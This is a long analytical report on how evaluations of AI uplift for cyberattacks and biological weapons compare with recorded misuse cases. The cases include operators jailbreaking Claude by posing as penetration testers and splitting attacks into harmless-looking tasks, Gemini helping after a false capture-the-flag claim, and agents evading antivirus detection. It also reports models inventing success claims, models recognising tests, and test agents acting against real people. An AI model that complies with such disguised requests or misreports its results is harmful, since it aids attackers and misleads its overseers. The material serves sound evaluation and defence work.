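For their case study, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot, worded so that they did not reveal a harmful purpose. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question five times. The models answered 90% to 99% of the questions, but only 33% to 55% of their responses were correct. When the questions stated the harmful purpose, the models complied 64% to 81% of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate, because a chatbot sped up known techniques but its user still needed technical knowledge.

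That judgement was reasonable for the chatbots of the time, but free agent frameworks have since made agents easier to adopt. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had expected that attackers might adopt agents more widely once building the scaffolding stopped requiring great skill. They also acknowledged the main objection to their approach, which is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so broad testing provides an early warning. They answered that evaluators have limited resources and must set priorities somehow. The case study had no human participants, so it could not show whether a half-correct assistant would help a beginner or waste their time.

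### How many participants

Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = 13 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

In the earlier hypothetical, this comes to about 250 experts or 620 novices per group. RAND's whole trial had 157 participants across all skill levels.

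Methodologists disagree about how strict the threshold should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends 0.5% for new causal claims, partly because so many published findings fail to replicate. This would raise the number of novices to about 940 per group. Vaccaro and colleagues would rather tolerate false alarms than overlook a dangerous model. Their priority makes more sense for release decisions, because a developer can relax safeguards after a false alarm but may be unable to undo the harm from a missed danger.

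*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) proposes describing in detail how AI changes people's work instead of seeking statistical power. Such descriptions can explain why a model helps, but they can't show how often it helps, and the number of successful attacks depends on that frequency.

A small trial that finds no significant uplift doesn't show that there was none. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any uplift large enough to matter. An 18-point gain among RAND's novices would matter a great deal if real.

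Large trials may also be out of date by the time they are published. RAND finished testing people in January 2026 and published in May, by which time an agent using April's models could solve all the challenges. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how uplift changes with benchmark scores, then predicting uplift for each new model. The prediction would need trials of many models, and a change in scaffolding could make it inaccurate. The change from RAND's chatbots to agents took months, and a formula based on chatbot trials would not have accounted for it.

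### Uplift in a case file

Anthropic's investigators try to judge how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each attack they find. They have no control group, so they must imagine how the attack would have gone without AI. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The gain in speed from AI depends on how long the same person would have taken with ordinary scripts, which nobody observed.

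Comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't would not solve the problem, because the most capable or ambitious may adopt it first. It would be better to compare the same attackers before and after they adopted AI, while allowing for other changes. Suppose a gang goes from four victims a month to ten after adopting AI, while similar gangs without it go from four to six because a flaw in popular software has made attacks easier. AI then accounts for about four of the gang's six additional monthly victims. This estimate assumes that the gang's victims would have risen by the same amount as the other gangs' without AI, and that the other gangs weren't using AI, which investigators would struggle to confirm.

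Investigators could also look at what happens when an attacker suddenly loses access to a model, for example because a victim cancels a stolen key. If the attacks slow down at once and speed up when the attacker finds another key, AI was probably doing much of the work. If the pace doesn't change, the attacker may not have needed AI, or may have switched to another company's model the same day.

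## Cyberattacks: what evaluations predicted and what attackers did

Cyber misuse is a good field for checking predictions against events, because evaluators have run many hacking tests and investigators have recorded many AI-assisted attacks. Until early 2026, most tests underestimated what attackers could achieve, mainly because testers gave the models poorer tools and less human help than attackers did. Since then, test scores have risen faster than confirmed harm, partly because the tests are easier than many real attacks, and probably also because they leave out safeguards and restricted access.

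| Period | What tests found | What attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges | Mostly asked for advice and pieces of code |
| Mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 reached a valuable target in 3 of 40 test networks with ordinary tools, and in 37 with a special toolkit | GTG-2002 used a coding agent to steal data and extort its owners |
| Autumn 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 multi-stage attacks | GTG-1002 had AI agents do most of the work of an espionage campaign |
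| Spring and summer 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network | Spies, criminals and a lone activist ran agents against dozens of organisations |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra completed a much harder simulated attack in all 12 runs | British officials saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks |

Four operations have enough published detail to separate what the attackers attempted, what they achieved and what AI contributed.

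| Operation | Attempted | Achieved | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | Extortion of at least 17 organisations | Theft of medical, financial and government data; payments unknown | Ran much of the attack and planned the extortion for one criminal |
| GTG-1002 | Break-ins at about 30 organisations | A handful of confirmed break-ins | An estimated 80–90% of the tactical work |
| GTG-20006 | Espionage against more than 20 organisations | Mail from at least eight, and one government's identity records | Worked at every stage, while people chose the targets |
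| GTG-10007 | Attacks on about 50 organisations and a search for unknown flaws | Data or access from at least three, and more than a dozen possible flaws in a month | Searched for flaws and wrote exploits unattended |

### GTG-2002: extortion in mid-2025

GTG-2002 stole data and threatened to publish it, rather than locking victims' files as ransomware gangs do. According to Anthropic, Claude ran commands and also made decisions, including which data to take. When Windows' built-in antivirus software detected a disguised program, Claude wrote new code and suggested other disguises. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the victim organisation, selling its data to other criminals and blackmailing people named in the files.

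Anthropic described the 17 organisations as potentially affected and gave no figure for payments, so we know much more about what this criminal attempted than about what they earned. The company also argued that AI let one person have the impact of a whole team. The number of victims makes this plausible but does not prove it.

An evaluator who looked at the results with the toolkit in Singer and colleagues' tests would have predicted the break-ins, but not the extortion that followed. Testing for extortion would be cheap and fairly safe. Evaluators could give two groups of people the financial records of an invented company, let only one group use a model, and ask experienced ransom negotiators to judge each group's demands.

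### GTG-1002: espionage in September 2025

The GTG-1002 operators chose their targets, which included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude that they worked for security firms testing clients' defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

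Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness and breaking in, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. People therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the time in these examples. Anthropic's estimate for the whole campaign implies that people did 10–20% of the work, presumably because it includes choosing targets and setting up.

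Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), archived in the AI Incident Database, reports that outside researchers doubted the estimate. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* names Dan Tentler as one of the people whose views Ars Technica reported.

There are good reasons to be cautious about Anthropic's account of Claude's role. Tactical work has no standard unit, so Claude's share of it depends on whether one counts commands, hours or difficult decisions. Anthropic inferred Claude's independence partly from a pace of several operations per second. No person works that fast, but ordinary hacking scripts do, and the group relied mostly on free, widely used tools. Outsiders cannot check the logs, and MITRE's catalogue entry for the campaign is based on Anthropic's account, so it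 adds no independent support.

Anthropic's account is more credible because the company had the logs and published findings that made the attack look less impressive. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its output. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks by people using autonomous hacking software (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This supports the claim that attackers can delegate most of an intrusion, although it cannot confirm the figure of 80–90%.

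Even an exact figure for AI's share of the work would not measure uplift. If AI replaced 80–90% of human effort hour for hour, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets, though false leads would reduce that gain. The group also broke into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets, and a well-funded state team working by hand might have had a higher success rate on fewer targets.

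Most tests from that autumn gave little warning. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete hacking tasks with 80% reliability if they took a human expert about 16 minutes. Such tasks are much smaller than a complete intrusion, but an attacker with many targets doesn't need 80% reliability. A group with a 10% chance against each of 30 targets would expect three successes and have a 96% chance of at least one. The toolkit tests were again the best guide, because they gave the model tools similar to the group's own.

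Another lesson evaluators could take from GTG-1002 is to record when a model falsely claims success. A simulated network usually has an automatic check for whether an attack succeeded, so a model isn't penalized for reporting break-ins that never happened, whereas a real operator has to investigate each one.

### GTG-20006: espionage in 2026

Anthropic connects GTG-20006 with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 mainly targeted Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, along with makers of military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-component manufacturers and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

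Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that the group targeted in planning, scouting or live attacks. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described the campaign as having "hit" more than 20 government and defence organisations. An evaluator who treated all of them as breaches would overestimate the group's success.

AI's most important contribution was probably keeping the malware hidden. When defenders identify a malicious program, they can share a description of it so that security products block it everywhere. The attackers then have to build a replacement. GTG-20006's agents monitored whether security products detected its programs, and rebuilt any that were detected until they passed. A person mostly adjusted the agents' instructions. Anthropic thinks attackers could now, in theory, replace malware faster than defenders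 learn to detect it, but it published no comparison of the two speeds.

A simulated network without defenders could not have revealed this ability. Irregular's CyScenarioBench comes closer to testing it because it includes reactive monitoring software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on the benchmark, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges at least once, some of them on avoiding detection.

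A better test for this kind of attacker would last for weeks. Defenders would update their detection rules several times, and the evaluator would record how long the attackers took to recover each time, with and without AI.

### GTG-10007: a search for unknown flaws

GTG-10007 was a team of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha. Their agents examined the software inside network and security devices, guessed where it was vulnerable, wrote code to exploit the weakness and tested the code on copies in a laboratory. One such process produced more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month. In other research, the group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory.

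The group also took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, and gained access to a retailer's live systems. Anthropic did not connect these breaches to the new flaws. Some of the group's access came through weak or stolen passwords, so the breaches are poor evidence of what its research into flaws achieved.

The case is also weaker evidence about beginners than it might seem. Anthropic identified the two students as members of a larger team, although CyberScoop describes the operators as two undergraduates. One of the students had interned at a security company and was being considered for an offensive hacking job at another.

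The closest existing test is Irregular's FrontierCyber, which asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GTG-10007 used Claude, so these figures do not show how well its own model would have scored. But they do give evaluators a reason to be careful about dismissing a low success rate. A team that can run a model on 100 devices, day and night, might expect around 15 useful results even if the model succeeds on only 15% of tasks.

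Tests based on old flaws can have the opposite problem. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, but 39.0% after OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. Some of the difference may be because the model was familiar with the older flaws, although the new ones may also be harder. The lower score is more relevant to a group like GTG-10007, but the higher one may better describe the danger to an organisation that is years behind on its updates.

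### Why tests underestimated attackers

The attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were weaker than the company's best. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. No model completed the simulation before April 2026. The Decoder reports that the later Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. An evaluator might have concluded from these results that Opus models were not yet dangerous in real networks.

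Attackers achieved a lot with models of this class. GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist who used stolen keys, got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations on their target list. In about 34 hours, one affiliate of the ShinyHunters gang collected more than 2,100 login tokens covering over 40 organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic did not say which version of each model these attackers used, so their results can only be loosely compared with test scores.

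The attackers also had advantages that a model in a test lacks. Many started with stolen passwords. They could switch to an easier target or step in when an agent got stuck. A test in which a model works alone against one assigned network will therefore miss a lot of what a person and a model can do together.

The consulting firm Booz Allen, which has a business interest in cyber defence, similarly argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". It says evaluators should test the model together with its tools and its freedom to act. Singer and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they changed the tools and kept the same model.

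A recent safety improvement may make cyber tests less realistic. The AI Security Institute (AISI) used to give agents internet access during some of these tests because real attackers have it. After agents took action against real people, AISI paused its riskiest tests. It tightened internet access before resuming them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The change was clearly necessary, but an agent that cannot look up a newly published flaw may perform worse in a test than it would in a real attack. Evaluators could reduce this difference by giving agents a saved copy of public security websites.

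Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could cause evaluators to miss dangerous abilities.

### What the latest range results can show

AISI's range scores rose very quickly in 2026.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
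| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two Mythos Preview results show that a model can improve between releases. In April it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A few weeks later, a newer version of the same model completed the whole attack twice as often. Each version had ten runs, so chance could explain that increase, but the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

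The older ranges are easier than many real networks. The attacker starts with access, no one responds to the attack, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) does not penalise setting off alarms. Zero Energy is a response to some of these criticisms. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant an attack route, so the models had to find their own.

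In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of a simulated attack, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power. But the simulation had no security team, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve runs are also too few to measure the success rate precisely, since a model with a true rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20. The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to other networks, because every run attacked the same one.

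These limitations make it hard to predict success against a real company, but they do not explain the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, possibly with the same head start. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded to the result by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

Some real networks are also no better defended than a cyber range. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. In a more controlled exercise, AISI staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's research platform, and found several real ones in two weeks.

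The accidental break-ins are good evidence that models can get into some real organisations' systems, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody has published how many other systems the models tried and failed to enter.

### Familiar attacks and new flaws

Anthropic concluded that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. The NCSC likewise found that the weaknesses attackers were exploiting with autonomous tools were not new. These findings might suggest that evaluators worry too much about models that discover unknown flaws.

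The conclusion is only partly right, because a familiar kind of attack can use a new flaw. GTG-50029 used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented weakness in the popular website software WordPress. The exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. GTG-10007 also found previously unknown flaws, and Google believes criminals used AI to develop the zero-day exploit it reported in May.

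Still, the most dangerous capabilities that evaluations test for go far beyond what most attackers need. OpenAI classes a model's cyber abilities as Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given a general goal. The company said its preliminary tests of Astra could not rule out this level. None of the four operations shows AI doing anything so difficult without help. The attackers used weaker models and harmed organisations that had left passwords exposed or software out of date.

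A threshold for attacks on hardened systems helps prevent a national emergency, but it gives no warning of a large increase in ordinary crime. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale, without fundamentally changing their goals. To detect this change, evaluators need a second threshold based on how many ordinary organisations one person could break into in a month.

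### No recorded attacks with Anthropic's strongest models

Anthropic found no one using Fable or Mythos for malicious hacking between December 2025 and August 2026. If these models are as capable as they appeared in tests, one might expect criminals to have used them by now.

Some attackers did want better models than they could get. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success. This attacker probably went without the model because access was restricted, not because of a lack of interest.

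Safeguards may have stopped other attackers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use tricks to try to get forbidden help from a model, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. If an attacker tried ten independent tricks, the chance that at least one would work is 59% on Astra and almost 100% on Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated failures can lead to a ban, so the stronger safeguards could discourage more people than this calculation implies. These results are for OpenAI's models, so they don't show how well Anthropic's safeguards work.

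Attackers have gotten help from earlier models by telling simple lies. Google describes a Chinese group that had broken into a system and asked Gemini for help with it. Gemini refused, but gave useful advice once the group claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest.

Many attackers may also be satisfied with the models they already have. Google found in May 2026 that the most common malicious use of language models was still research and troubleshooting. An older model can do much of that. Other attackers could have used Fable or Mythos without Anthropic noticing.

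Anthropic could help separate these explanations by publishing how many hacking requests each model refuses, adjusted for its number of users. Many refusals on Fable would suggest that attackers are interested and that safeguards are stopping at least some of them. Few refusals would point to limited access or lack of interest. When models that anyone can download become as good at hacking as Mythos, quick adoption by attackers would mean that safeguards and restricted access had probably been holding back demand.

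Until then, the absence of cases is weak evidence that the tests exaggerate the danger. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, but most criminals have to use the public version of a model. A model could succeed in every test and still have no record of misuse because its safeguards work.

### More flaws, and how many of them attackers exploit

Attacks can be measured through software flaws, without relying on AI developers' logs. In early November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that AI was helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in one month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

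When the number of known flaws is growing this fast, an evaluator should look at the number of flaws attackers exploit as well as the share. Suppose researchers record 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit 1.4% of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws would double from 700 to 1,400. If attackers could exploit only 700 again in the second year, the share would fall to 0.7%.

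Even then, the harm would not necessarily double, because a flaw that one spy used once counts the same as one that criminals used against thousands of companies. AI could also raise the count by helping defenders notice attacks they would otherwise have missed.

Three weeks after Horne's warning, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Some of these may have replaced attacks that the same criminals would otherwise have carried out by hand.

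The NCSC attributed much of the rise to free hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, so the newly discovered flaws do not seem to have caused the rise. To forecast attacks over the next few months, an evaluator should give more weight to how many neglected systems an agent can break into each day than to how many unknown flaws it can find.

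## Biological and conventional weapons: testing with few recorded cases

Anthropic has pointed out that every safety framework released by a leading AI company refers to biological risk. Yet the developers' reports contain no confirmed case of anyone using AI to build a biological weapon. Most tests concern novices, but the few published cases involve trained scientists. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from these cases whether they exaggerate or understate the danger from novices, but the cases suggest that they should test more for the kinds of help that trained scientists want from AI.

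Anthropic found people using Claude to write software for rockets and drones, and chose some of its new conventional weapons tests in response. These tests match recorded misuse more closely than the biological weapons tests do, although they cover only part of what the users wanted.

### A novice and a known agent

Most biological evaluations start from a scenario in which someone with little training recreates a disease agent that scientists have already described. This person has to choose an agent, obtain the materials, produce the agent, check that it works and release it. Much of the knowledge needed is in scientific papers, so the scenario assumes that novices mainly lack skill, and that a model could teach them. There are far more novices than virologists, so even a low success rate among novices could matter.

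Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk class for biology. OpenAI was concerned about "novice uplift".

The word "novice" covers very different people, though. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's test results and safeguards, sets two thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It passes the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need for a new weapon. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed the lower threshold, and it judges that the model has not passed the higher one.

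Evaluators' concern about a model can depend on the skill of the user. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards in 2025 in case it helped people with basic training. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said the same model was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user.

### How little history rules out

Biological attacks by people outside government are rare. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, making 751 people ill but killing nobody. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s but caused no known casualties. It later killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground with a chemical weapon. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded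 that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory.

The only one of these three attackers who killed anyone with a biological agent was, according to the FBI, an expert with a laboratory. Aum's failure suggests that money and degrees were not enough. It may have failed because biological weapons are too hard for almost everyone, or because it lacked the kind of practical advice that a good model could now provide.

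Half a century without a non-state biological attack that killed 100,000 people only shows that the yearly chance of one is below about 6% (three divided by 50). That limit is 20 times the 0.3% that experts gave for a human-caused epidemic of that size. Nearly all of that period also came before AI could help attackers, and nobody knows how many people tried and gave up.

### Novices on a computer

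Trials of written and computer-based work have found large benefits from AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually did one task, either with AI or without it. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

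People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four task sets with expert scores. Safeguards did not hinder participants much, since 89.6% reported little difficulty obtaining information that could have harmful uses.

The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so some participants may have improved their scores just by copying the models' answers. Some participants had evaluated language models before, so they may have been better than ordinary novices at getting answers from them.

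A smaller trial, reported in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), used a more demanding baseline. It compared novices who used an early version of the company's Beam model with novices who used Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. Both groups wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, and graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

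Even if AI helps many more people plan an attack, it may add few capable attackers. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, 100 of them can write a sound plan, and 50 can do the laboratory work. Most people with laboratory skills will know some biology, so suppose 40 of the 50 can also write the plan. If AI gave all 1,000 a sound plan, the number of people with one would rise tenfold, but the number who also had the laboratory skills would rise only from 40 to 50.

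In this example, the ten people who matter have practical skills but not enough knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, similarly suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than complete novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

### Novices in a laboratory

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, writes that when OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on the troubleshooting test in early 2025, nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The trial's main result surprised the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed.

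The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three main tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

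Half the participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other half could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, as did five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase, which would have raised it to about 17%. The result does rule out a fivefold increase. Parry and colleagues' forecasters associated a doubling of outbreak risk with a future trial finding an increase of that size.

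The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. The organisers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that the trial had little statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the tasks, a trial of this size would have failed to detect the effect nearly two times out of three.

The AI group did slightly better on measures of partial progress. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of those steps. After the main analysis found no clear benefit, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.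 The most natural reading is that AI gave a modest benefit, but this calls for caution because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results.

The participants' behaviour helps explain why the benefit was small. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes with DNA sequences, which novices would struggle to spot. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos show what a procedure looks like. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

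Some features of the trial would make real novices look weaker than they are. Participants could not study the tasks outside the sessions, 40% of the AI group never sent a model a picture of their work, and the models are now well over a year old. Other features make novices look stronger, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks that nobody had to join into one project. A person acting alone would have to find a laboratory and materials, carry out the whole project, and then release the agent, which the trial did not cover.

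*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The paper's totals for the internet-only group's second attempt do not add up, and experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the final success rates are of little use.

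The pilot was more useful for showing how advice can fail. An earlier version of the set-up used ChatGPT with vision and voice, which kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A written test would probably not reveal this kind of error.

### What experts gain

Tests with experts have had mixed results. Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and to rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning help that saves an expert meaningful time. One chemist gave it 0, while two others considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. The model gave over-optimistic plans and invented some figures. Users who knew enough to challenge it often caught these errors, while others tended to carry them forward.

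In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Only two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but graders could not reliably tell those two teams' plans from the others. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without AI to test that opinion, and five teams are too few to measure how much expertise the model replaced.

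Written results have also improved but fall short of a complete plan. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the evaluations of the earlier Mythos Preview, plans from a virology trial still averaged 4.3 critical failures.

Anthropic's conclusions are more worrying than the median rating. The company thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-funded attackers, and that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else. A model can do this without being able to replace a world-leading specialist, so reporting only whether it passed Anthropic's higher threshold would leave out much of the help it could give attackers.

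### Five scientists' projects

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. As far as the company knew, no other private company had published evidence of this kind. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

| Research | How the users got access | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus, planned at a military institute | Covert platform serving dozens of scientists | Blocked a grant application, later edited research documents |
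| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Servers that hid the user's location | Helped with planning and data analysis |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Reseller with more than a dozen customers | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Venoms, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | From a region Anthropic does not serve | Helped build a catalogue and design software |
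| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | From a region Anthropic does not serve | Helped with design work and progress reports |

The people in these cases were working scientists, several with state support or links to state laboratories. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The same research could lead to vaccines, medicines or weapons. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the first project into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

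None of the five resembles the novice in the standard scenario. The scientists already had training and colleagues, and some had laboratories. They wanted help with grant applications, data, experimental plans and software. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's safeguards had confined the researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical. Help with writing can still matter if it lets a laboratory start more projects. To assess that, an evaluator would need to measure the time saved, which a test of whether a novice can make a virus does not do.

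The cases do not refute the novice scenario, because Anthropic was unlikely to find a novice in the same way. In all five, people got around the company's regional restrictions. A student in Ohio who wanted to make a pathogen would not need to hide their location. If a classifier blocked the student's first question, the episode would probably look too minor for a report on the most notable cases. A novice using a downloaded model would not appear in Anthropic's records.

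They do not confirm it either, because a scientist getting a grant application written in an hour is not evidence about whether a beginner could do the experiments.

To learn more about novices, evaluators need counts of blocked requests, with some indication of each user's skill and persistence. A developer could publish these as ranges without revealing what anyone asked. The novice scenario would deserve more weight if thousands of people without training kept trying after a refusal, but curiosity would be the more likely explanation if almost everyone stopped after one question.

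The cases also suggest a fairly safe test. Evaluators could ask teams of trained biologists to plan a harmless research project, give half the teams a model, and have independent scientists judge the plans without knowing which teams had used it. The test should include older models, since the bird flu researcher did weeks of work using models with weaker safeguards.

### Research that only looks suspicious

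Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harmful use. An evaluator who counted every effort as misuse would have been wrong most of the time, even though the search covered only institutions that concerned Anthropic.

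Rare intentions are hard to identify even with a good classifier. Suppose 1,000 research projects use a model and two of them are for weapons. A classifier that flags 90% of weapons projects and 5% of the rest would flag about 52 projects, about 50 of them harmless.

Some signs that look incriminating are weak evidence. A scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location to use Claude for anything, including cancer research. The scientist in the toxin case told Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports. That instruction deserves more attention than a hidden location, but people also keep research secret for commercial and bureaucratic reasons.

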